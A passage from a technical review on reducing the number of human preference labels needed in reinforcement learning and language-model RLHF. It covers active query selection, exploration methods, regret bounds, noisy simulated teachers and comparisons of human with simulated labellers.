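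Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately, using a standard training method on an 8-billion-parameter model with labels from a reward model. After three rounds, a model trained on comparisons with its own responses beat the original model 91.2% of the time, while one trained on comparisons with the original's responses beat it 89.4% of the time. The difference is small, but win rates this high don't distinguish the two models well. The distribution of rewards was more informative, and it hardly changed between the second and third rounds when the original model was the opponent.

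More recent work suggests that large gaps are mainly a problem early in training. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study one-step problems, in which the agent's choice does not lead to further states. Their algorithm picks both options together, favouring pairs that look good and whose difference is uncertain. κ appears in a smaller term of their regret bound but not in the leading one, because a successful algorithm ends up comparing the best options with one another, where the gap is close to zero. If the same holds for longer tasks, a good starting policy would avoid many of the extra queries that large gaps require.

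Some recent bounds still contain an exponential factor. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) shows that an agent penalized for straying from a reference policy can achieve logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus, but the bound still has an exponential factor under a Bradley-Terry teacher.

### Adding new queries to old labels

Developers often have a set of old comparisons and can collect a few new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the best final policy in this situation, without regard to performance during learning. Its algorithm, PSPL, uses the old comparisons to form a probability distribution over reward functions and over how the environment works. It then draws twice from this distribution, computes the best policy for each draw, and asks the teacher to compare one run of each. Both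 policies could plausibly be the best, so the teacher's answer tends to help decide which policy to choose.

PSPL also accounts for the quality of the old labels, using one number for how consistently the rater chose and another for how well the rater knew the true reward. In practice, the program approximates each draw by refitting to a random part of the data, which is much like training one member of an ensemble. It keeps each old label with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75.

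On two small control problems, with five trials each, the final policy improved with more old labels and with a more competent rater. PSPL also beat an earlier algorithm that started from the same data. Its theoretical bound falls with the square root of the number of new queries and exponentially with the number of old labels. The theory is less convincing than the experiments because the published formula still approaches zero when the rater is wrong half the time, even though such labels carry no information about which run is better.

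### Where the assumptions fail

A neural network learns its own features, and they change as labels arrive, so an information matrix computed earlier may describe features the network no longer uses. Counting every weight as a feature does not help, because d³ is about 200 trillion for a network with 60,000 weights. Some proofs do cover neural networks. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) includes an algorithm covered by such a proof, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a bound for extremely wide networks, which behave almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. Practical reward models are not that wide. Many of the proofs also require a nearly optimal policy, which training a policy network does not guarantee.

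Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds are far too high to use for planning how many queries to ask. With ten features, reward gaps of at most 1 and ε of 0.1, κ × d³ / ε² is about 500,000, while the pole-balancing agents needed at most 150 labels.

Real teachers also depart from the Bradley-Terry formula. At a gap of 8 it allows one wrong answer in about 3,000, but people misread questions and press wrong keys far more often than that. Teachers can also share a consistent bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M teachers who each label every pair over K rounds. Each teacher's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω, added up over all rounds. Their algorithm's regret is of order

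√(K / M) + ω

and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 10,000 rounds, 4 teachers and ω of 20, the two terms are 50 and 20. Quadrupling the number of teachers halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Treating the same labels as unbiased can raise regret to the order of ω × √K, or 2,000. The algorithm also loses its advantage if the bias never stops. A teacher whose probabilities are off by 0.05 in every round reaches an ω of 500 after 10,000 rounds, and it keeps growing.

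### Using the bounds in practice

A developer can use the scaling with ε to estimate how many labels to collect. If a pilot with 100 labels leaves the agent 20% short of its target, the theory suggests about 400 labels for a 10% shortfall and 1,600 for 5%. If quadrupling the labels cuts the shortfall by much less than half, the remaining error probably comes from something more labels can't fix, such as a biased teacher or a poor learning algorithm.

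The results on reward gaps suggest comparing the current policy with a recent version of itself and replacing that version as the agent improves. A win rate above about 90% is a sensible signal to replace it, because each answer then gives less than half a bit of information on average.

Optimal design can be adapted to a neural network by treating the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features and recomputing the matrix after every update. This loses the guarantee but still filters out near-duplicate queries with little computation. The program should also be able to skip part of a batch when the reward models already agree on it, which requires paying teachers for their time or for the labels they give rather than for a fixed quota.

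## Saving human choices when training language models

A language model starts preference training with a much better policy than a robot does. It has learned from a vast amount of text, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on written examples, so even its first responses are good enough for a teacher to judge. The other two ways to save choices, pair selection and exploration, become almost the same step. A robot has to reach an unfamiliar state before anyone can see what it does there, but a language model can write many responses to one prompt within seconds. Developers can therefore explore by generating more responses than the teacher will see, then asking the teacher to compare two whose ranking is uncertain. The teacher reads only one pair, chosen from 120 possible pairs if the model writes 16 responses or from 4,950 if it writes 100.

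### Choosing responses from a fixed model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported what they believed to be the first substantial saving of this kind. They trained only the reward model and left the language model, Google's small Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, the system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so a better reward model led directly to better answers.

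Their best method, double Thompson sampling, uses an ensemble of ten small reward models that read Gemini Nano's internal features:

1. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. The program draws one of the ten reward models at random and takes the response with the highest score under it.
3. It draws a reward model again and takes the highest-scoring response under that one. If this is the same response, it keeps drawing, and after 30 failures it takes a random response instead.
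4. The teacher compares the two.

They also tested a method called infomax, which picks the pair with the highest variance in predicted outcome. This is disagreement sampling under another name. Suppose two reward models score four responses like this:

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

The predicted probability that C beats D is 0.95 under one model and 0.05 under the other. For A beating B, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the predictions differ more for that pair, even though the system will never return either response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because each is the best response under one of the models.

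A simulated teacher, built on the larger Gemini Pro model, answered the queries. It was deliberately inconsistent, like a pool of people with different tastes, and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average. Over five runs, double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses queries to gather information that does not help find good responses, as in the case of C and D.

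### Updating the language model after every batch

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind then let the language model learn too. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and asked one query per prompt in batches of 64. They compared four algorithms:

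| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair the teacher sees | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The model from the latest round | Two random responses | Every 25,600 choices, retraining from the start |
| Online | The current model | Two random responses out of 16 | After every 64 choices |
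| Information-directed exploration | The current model | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 choices |

In the last algorithm, each batch goes through these steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts. At every point in a response, it samples from the five likeliest tokens (words or parts of words).
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the outcome of all 120 pairs for each prompt, and the teacher sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.
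3. The main reward model takes a training step on the 64 choices, and then the ensemble does.
4. The language model takes a training step on two pairs per prompt, each in both orders: the pair the teacher saw, and the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward.
5. The language model takes another step on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

Step 5 makes more use of each label, because a reward model can score any number of responses without taking up a person's time.

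One hundred complete reward models of this size would require far too much computation, so the members of the ensemble share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its output, which add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member has two of these small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the second network learns to offset the first, and the members' predictions converge. Elsewhere, the random networks keep the predictions apart. This avoids the problem of untrained reward models making similar predictions only because none of them has learned anything. But the ensemble cannot reveal errors in the features that all its members share.

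One prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so the teacher's choice between them is informative.

### A small push that prevents collapse

Online training of this kind often improves a language model for a while and then ruins it. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant, ε, to the signal that tells the language model how strongly to favour a response:

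signal for response Y = P(Y over Y′) − 1/2 + ε

Y′ is the other response in the pair. A positive signal makes Y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of beating Y′, the signals without ε are 0.30 for Y and −0.30 for Y′. Adding an illustrative ε of 0.05 changes them to 0.35 and −0.25.

They call this constant an affirmative nudge. In their tests, stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoided the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

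The nudge probably works because making one response less likely does not determine which others become more likely. Some of the lost probability may go to the better response, but some may go to text that neither the teacher nor the reward model has judged. After hundreds of updates, the model could drift into writing nonsense. With the nudge, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones, which keeps probability on responses like those the model already writes. In the standard theory of this type of training, a constant added to every signal cancels out on average, but it need not cancel here because the program samples only from the five most likely tokens and trains on selected pairs.

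A second safeguard keeps the language model close to a moving average of its own recent weights. The model can therefore move far from its starting point, but only gradually.

### How much of the saving comes from exploration

Information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The comparison measured how often the simulated teacher preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. At Lambert's price of a dollar per human label, collecting 180,000 fewer would save $180,000.

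The tenfold saving combines the effects of two changes to the offline algorithm, updating the language model along the way and choosing the pairs. The online algorithm makes only the first change, so its advantage over offline training comes mainly from frequent updates, and the further advantage of information-directed exploration comes mainly from choosing pairs. Information-directed exploration also uses a slightly more complex main reward model, but the same change did not help the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues conclude that frequent updates and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they give the tenfold figure only for the two together.

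Offline training is also a weak baseline. Developers who buy preference data in weekly batches can already update the model between batches, much as the periodic algorithm does, so they should expect a smaller saving than tenfold. Getting the full benefit would mean updating the models after every 64 choices, or more than 300 times over 20,000 choices. That requires teachers who are available throughout training and a system that can send them new responses quickly.

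Infomax performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, yet the 2026 system uses essentially the infomax rule to choose pairs. A likely explanation is that the language model now learns. When the model is fixed, it keeps writing poor responses and infomax keeps selecting them. Once the model learns to stop writing them, most uncertain pairs come to involve responses it might actually give. This is the language model equivalent of asking about an agent's current behavior. Asghari and colleagues do not compare the two rules directly, so double Thompson sampling might still do better.

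### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper also projects that the algorithm would need a million choices to match offline training on a billion. The projection comes from fitting this curve to each algorithm's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted to the data. When n equals a, the win rate is 0.5, so the trained model is no better than the starting one. Each tenfold increase in n reduces the share of comparisons that the trained model loses by the same factor. If b were 0.2, for example, ten times as many choices would reduce losses from 30% to 19%.

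The saving grows with n if the exploring algorithm has a larger b than offline training. To match exploration with n choices, offline training needs a number of choices proportional to n^k, where k is the exploring algorithm's b divided by offline training's b. A saving of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that k is about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to k. With the same saving at 20,000, a k of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 at a million choices, and a k of 2.5 would give about 3,500.

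Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving also assumes that the offline curve would hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The curve may well flatten before then. All the curves in the 2024 experiments appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. If offline training levelled off below the win rate that exploration reaches, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it, and the thousandfold ratio would be meaningless.

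A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback answered all the queries in place of people, and it also judged the final results. It sampled its answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learned reward model assumes but people follow only roughly. The prompts came from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they do not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. An independent test with human teachers would therefore be valuable.

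### Choosing pairs without a separate reward model

Many developers avoid the separate reward model altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as that response's reward:

reward = β × log(current probability / starting probability)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made response A 100 times as likely as before and response B a tenth as likely. Their rewards are 0.46 and −0.23, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 67% chance of being chosen over B. Training adjusts the model's weights until such predictions fit the teacher's choices.

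#### Asking only about close pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use these rewards to decide when to ask. If the rewards of two responses differ by less than a threshold, the program asks the teacher. If they differ by more, it takes the model's own prediction as the label. (One of the published equations has this the wrong way round, but the text and the query counts fit the rule described here.)

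They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and an existing set of 62,000 labelled pairs. The score is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO on every pair | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Close pairs only | 43,000 | 58.50 |
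| Close pairs, with the model's predictions for the rest | 24,000 | 58.59 |
| Close pairs, with the model's predictions for the rest | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ji and colleagues report that their method beats ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO gained almost nothing from its last 26,000 labels, so nearly half of its labels were unnecessary even without the new method. A fairer estimate of the saving is about a third, because the new method with 24,000 labels scored almost the same as ordinary DPO with 35,700.

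This saving depends on using the model's own predictions as extra labels, not on asking about close pairs. Without those predictions, the method scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO while using more labels. The best average also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The new method scored 45.5 on it, against 41.9 for ordinary DPO on every pair. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 0.3 points lower. None of the six measures which response people prefer, so the results show little about how well the model learned the teacher's preferences.

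#### Covering new directions

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs in a way that resembles optimal design. For each response, it computes the gradient of the DPO reward, which lists how much the reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. It represents a pair by the difference between the two responses' gradients, and looks for pairs whose difference points in a direction that earlier queries have not covered. If those queries covered one direction nine times as heavily as another, a new pair in the neglected direction scores three times as high.

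Three adjustments make this practical:

- The program computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.
- It scales every gradient to the same length, because long responses tend to have smaller gradients and the program would otherwise favour short ones.
- It updates its record of covered directions after every choice, so a batch does not fill up with near-duplicates.

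Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO picked 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. A reward model trained on human preferences gave the labels and scored the results. With the same number of labels, ActiveDPO generally earned more reward than random selection and two other active methods, although its lead nearly disappeared by the last round in one of the tests on the largest model, Llama-2. Lin and colleagues did not report how many more labels random selection would need to catch up, so the results do not support a specific estimate of the labels saved.

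Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model without a separate reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online algorithm. A separate reward model can score many new responses between queries, as in step 5 of their algorithm, which may explain much of the difference.

### Finding responses the model rarely writes

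All these methods choose among responses that the model already writes. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, 16 attempts will almost never include it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can defeat online DPO even in a problem with only two possible responses. For some starting models, the method has a substantial chance of making no useful progress for

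½ × exp(1 / (8β))

rounds. With β at 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, and with β at 0.005 it is about 36 billion. A small β lets the model move far from its starting point, but it does not help the model discover where to go.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α × sum of log(probability of each comparison response)

In the basic version, the comparison responses come from the starting model. Training minimises the loss, so the new term makes these familiar responses less likely and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. If an unfamiliar response turns out to be bad, the teacher's choices soon make it less likely again. XPO is optimistic in that it favours responses that could still be good until the labels rule them out. The number of labels needed for its guarantee still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, a problem that SE-POPO later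 addressed.

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a preference model as the teacher. The table shows scores on two chat benchmarks, with and without the new term:

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

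XPO finished 2.0 points ahead of ordinary DPO on one benchmark and 2.3 on the other, but repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, according to the paper. After two rounds, XPO had not reached the level DPO reached after three, so even if its lead is real, it saves less than a third of the labels.

The paper also compares XPO with an existing model whose developers wrote eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. That model scored 31.7 and 23.1, so each method won on one benchmark, although XPO used a quarter as many responses. The difference in human effort would be larger, because finding the best and worst of eight responses by comparing them in pairs takes at least ten comparisons, while XPO needs one.

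### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether choosing pairs helps online DPO. They trained four models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward. The labels came from AI judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

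The active method won hardly any more comparisons than random selection, and sometimes fewer. Each cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues think current models learn so much in pretraining that a random sample of their own responses teaches them nearly everything else they need. If so, selecting pairs can improve little when the starting policy is strong.

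The one advantage they found was that the active method preserved the small Gemma-2B model's general abilities when they trained it to be harmless. With random selection, its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and the standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1 suggest that a few runs failed completely. With the active method, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The effect was much smaller in the stronger models. A developer could also guard against such failures by testing general abilities during training, which would add less time than a twentyfold slowdown.

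This study is good evidence against the method it tested, but it tested only one. Lin and colleagues included a version of the same method in their experiments, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. The methods that beat random selection measure uncertainty differently:

| Method | How it chooses | Compared with random or unselected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws from 10 reward models | About a tenth of the labels for the same performance |
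| Information-directed exploration | Variance across 100 reward models | Better than online training with random pairs |
| ActiveDPO | Directions that earlier pairs do not cover | Generally higher reward for the same number of labels |
| Close pairs only, without predicted labels | Small difference in one model's rewards | Slightly worse |
| The method Oh and colleagues tested | Unpredictable prompts, then a large difference in one model's rewards | No consistent difference |

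The methods in the last two rows rely on a single model's rewards. Choosing pairs with a small reward difference has the same weakness as entropy sampling, because the two responses may be equally good. Choosing pairs with a large difference is no better. Early in training, a large difference may be a mistake worth correcting, but later it is usually right, so the label adds little. Several reward models, or a record of what earlier queries covered, help identify the pairs for which a label would be informative.

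This explanation fits all five results, but the studies also differ in their models, teachers and numbers of labels. A direct test would add an ensemble of reward models to the setup that Oh and colleagues used.

The variety of the responses matters too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took responses from 30 language models instead of from the model in training. Random pairs from this mixed pool produced poor training data. Two new methods favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One draws a reward function at random and takes the best response under it, then draws another and takes the worst. With a large language model giving the preferences, datasets built this way matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

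Predictable answers generally teach little, but DPO can still benefit from them because it learns from the text of the responses as well as from the label. When a much stronger model wrote the winning response, training on it works partly like learning from a demonstration. An earlier method uses no human choices. It pairs a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that this worked for DPO but not for training reward models. The method also can't teach a model about human preferences that existing models don't already reflect.

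For a developer who already trains online with a separate reward model, adding exploration is a fairly small change. The online algorithm that Asghari and colleagues tested generates 16 responses per prompt even when the pair to be labeled is picked at random, so choosing a better pair requires only the small extra networks. Moving from offline to frequent updates is a bigger change, but it also makes the labels more useful whichever pairs the teacher sees. If an AI model supplies the labels for less than a cent each, it is often simpler to buy more of them than to choose them carefully. When each label takes an expert ten minutes, even needing a third fewer labels justifies a good deal of computing.

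## Checking that a claimed saving is real

A paper that introduces a new method usually reports how many labels it saves. To find out whether the method really caused the saving, a researcher can run a controlled comparison in five steps:

1. Fix the budgets. Every method gets the same number of environment steps and runs at several label budgets, because one budget gives only one point on a curve.
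2. Choose the teacher. Simulated teachers make many repeats affordable, and people can then confirm the main result.
3. Run every method with several random seeds. The seed determines the networks' starting weights and the random choices during training, and results can differ widely from one seed to the next.
4. Compare true return. The accuracy of the reward model is no substitute, since Zhou and Biyik found that more accurate reward models did not lead to better agents.
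5. Remove one component of the new method at a time, to find out which one produces the saving.

Many of the experiments described so far leave out at least one of these steps, most often the human teacher.

### Two ways to measure a saving

Normalised return shows how close an agent comes to one that had access to the true reward:

normalised return = average true return with labels / average true return with the true reward

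The label ratio compares the budgets that two methods need to reach the same target:

label ratio = labels the baseline needs / labels the new method needs

These measures can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Suppose two methods have these normalised returns:

| Labels | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1,500 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
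| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With 500 labels, the new method earns a third more than the baseline. It also reaches 0.80 with those 500 labels, a threefold saving over the 1,500 the baseline needs. This ratio depends on the target. It is 2 for a target of 0.60, and it can't be calculated for 0.90 because the baseline has not reached that level with 3,000 labels and may never reach it. The gain at 500 labels is more useful to a developer who has already paid for that many, while the ratio is more useful to one who needs a robot of a certain quality, provided it is calculated for that quality.

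QPA, whose queries are about recent behaviour, shows the same effect. The label ratio was above 2 on both the walking task and the Cheetah running task, but the gains in reward were very different. QPA earned more than three times as much reward as PEBBLE with 60 labels on the walking task, and only 30% more with 140 labels on the Cheetah task.

Label ratios are least reliable where the baseline's curve is nearly flat. If the baseline scores 0.78 with 1,000 labels, 0.80 with 1,500 and 0.82 with 2,500, a measurement error of 0.02 can shift the number of labels it appears to need for 0.80 to anywhere between 1,000 and 2,500. If a new method needs 500 labels, the ratio could be anything from 2 to 5. Extending the curve beyond the data, as in the projected thousandfold saving for language models, makes the uncertainty much larger.

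Normalised return depends on the reference algorithm, so two methods need the same reference for a fair comparison. An agent that earns 600 scores 1.0 if the reference also earns 600, but only 0.6 if the reference is a better algorithm that earns 1,000. The formula fails when returns are negative. An agent with a return of −20 would score 2.0 against a reference of −10, although it did worse.

Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem with negative scores by using a different scale for Atari, on which 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best score that any of their own setups reached. A score of 1 does not mean the agent plays well, since even the best agent in Seaquest scored far below the human expert.

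### Six simulated teachers

An error-free simulated teacher makes every method look better than it would with people. The B-Pref benchmark therefore includes six teachers, five of which depart from the ideal in one way each. Lee and colleagues built them all from one program, which handles a pair of clips as follows:

1. If neither clip's true reward reaches a skip threshold, it discards the query.
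2. If the two rewards differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws an answer from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that answer.

The formula in step 3 is

P(A over B) = exp(β × G(A)) / (exp(β × G(A)) + exp(β × G(B)))

where G is the clip's total true reward, with each step multiplied by γ once for every step that follows it. A large β makes the teacher consistent, and a γ below 1 makes it pay more attention to the end of the clip.

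| Teacher | Setting that differs from the ideal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds) | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Makes mistakes, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers, whatever the pair |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls a tie on close pairs |
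| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

For the Myopic teacher, the last 20 steps of a 50-step clip carry 88% of the weight.

Both thresholds change during training:

threshold = 0.1 × agent's average return × clip length / episode length

For an agent that averages 600 points in episodes of 1,000 steps, the Skip teacher's threshold for a 50-step clip is 3 points. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so later clips need more points to meet it.

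The Stochastic teacher's reliability depends on the scale of the reward. If two clips earn 20.5 and 20 points, the teacher picks the better one 62% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise this to 99%. The same β can therefore produce an unreliable teacher on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

B-Pref has two walking tasks, for the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and two robot arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE's budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and were 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks. The agents receive exact measurements of positions and speeds, and the hidden reward gives points at almost every step. B-Pref therefore does not test whether a method works with camera images or rare rewards, and Lee and colleagues leave both to future work.

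The summary score, the interquartile mean, averages only the middle half of each method's ten runs, which can hide failures. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.95. The ordinary mean is 0.65 and the interquartile mean is 0.83, although a quarter of the runs learned nothing. A failed run in a simulation wastes only computing time, but with human teachers it wastes the whole label budget. At this failure rate, a developer who repeats the process until it works would need a third more labels on average. The number of failed runs is therefore worth reporting alongside the interquartile mean.

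Wrong labels often hurt both PEBBLE and Preference PPO. On Quadruped, allowing skips and ties helped more than requiring a definite answer to every query, so an experiment that forces a choice may underestimate how well a method can perform.

Softening labels, a standard precaution against wrong ones, brought only a marginal gain over five runs when Lee and colleagues tested it. They trained PEBBLE on Walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, changing each 1 to 0.95 and each 0 to 0.05, much as Christiano's group had allowed for random answers.

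Real people have several of these flaws at once. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's teachers to a setting where people judge one clip at a time and tests combinations of the flaws at two levels of severity.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher is equally likely to be wrong about an obvious pair and a nearly identical one. Suppose a person guesses on the most similar fifth of all pairs, getting half of them wrong, and labels the rest correctly. With random pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong. If a program selects only pairs from the most similar fifth, 50% are wrong, which is no better than chance. The Mistake teacher would get 10% wrong in both cases, so a test with it would make pair selection look better than it is.

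Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested mistakes that depend on what the clips show. They used RIME, a 2024 method designed to withstand wrong labels. RIME trusts labels that its reward model more or less expected, and reverses those that strongly contradict its predictions. The table shows its average true return on the running Cheetah over five runs, for different shares of wrong labels:

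| Where the wrong labels fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mixture of the last two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME has trouble detecting wrong labels on close pairs because the loss is nearly the same whether the label is right or wrong. If the reward model gives clip A a 52% chance of winning, the loss is 0.65 for an answer of A and 0.73 for an answer of B. At 95%, the losses are 0.05 and 3.0, so a mistake is much easier to detect.

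The third row has more errors than an honest teacher would make, because it reverses the label on every one of the closest pairs, and a person who could not see a difference would still be right about half the time. The effect also depends on the task. On Walker, mistakes on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards did less harm than random mistakes at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, though results varied a lot between runs.

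Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of the comparisons on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that methods for removing noise can fail when the noise depends on the clips. The Cheetah result supports that, but the other two are weaker evidence. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, and RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped.

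Vision-language models, which some researchers use as teachers, also tend to make mistakes on similar images. In a pole-balancing task where scores closer to zero are better, a small model got 46% of its answers wrong. The agent trained on those answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of wrong answers fell on random pairs. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but its agent scored worse than the one trained with random errors (−158 against −22). The results for the larger models come from single runs, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, the error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a teacher is.

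### People compared with programs

The two early studies with human labels got different results on how much worse people are than programs at labelling. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found human labels at least half as efficient as simulated ones. Human labels did better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it helped that people were told to favour an upright posture. In the Atari driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's score, which rarely overtook a car by chance.

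These comparisons are less precise than they look. Every human result is a single run, while the simulated results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled the clips for two of the robot tasks.

In the 2018 Atari experiments, human labels were clearly worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, better in Beamrider, and about as good in most of the other games. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human labels when they studied the learned rewards. They traced part of the gap to labellers trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. Labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped it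 in repetitive behaviour.

A low score with human labels can therefore mean that the method learned badly, or that it correctly learned a different goal. In another example, from the 2025 paper *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's true reward displayed above it to help with pairs that were hard to judge. In comparisons like one shown in the paper, most people still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy. The display also compromises the test, since any volunteer who used it was passing on the hidden reward.

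More recent studies have mostly found small gaps. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these scores for one method with both kinds of teacher, averaged over five seeds:

| Recordings | Simulated teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, mixed skill | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert skill | 108.1 | 90.8 |
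| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Almost all of the average loss comes from Walker. On the four arm tasks, labels from four people with no background in robotics worked nearly as well as the program's. But these agents learned from existing recordings, so the gap might be larger for an agent that starts without them.

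*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found a similarly small gap with ratings instead of comparisons. Simulated ratings worked only slightly better than ratings from eight people, even though the people often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

A saving measured with perfect labels may also be much smaller with real labels, which can contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues added random mistakes to the simulated labels for their forward-backward method. As the error rate approached 50%, every method got worse and their method's advantage shrank.

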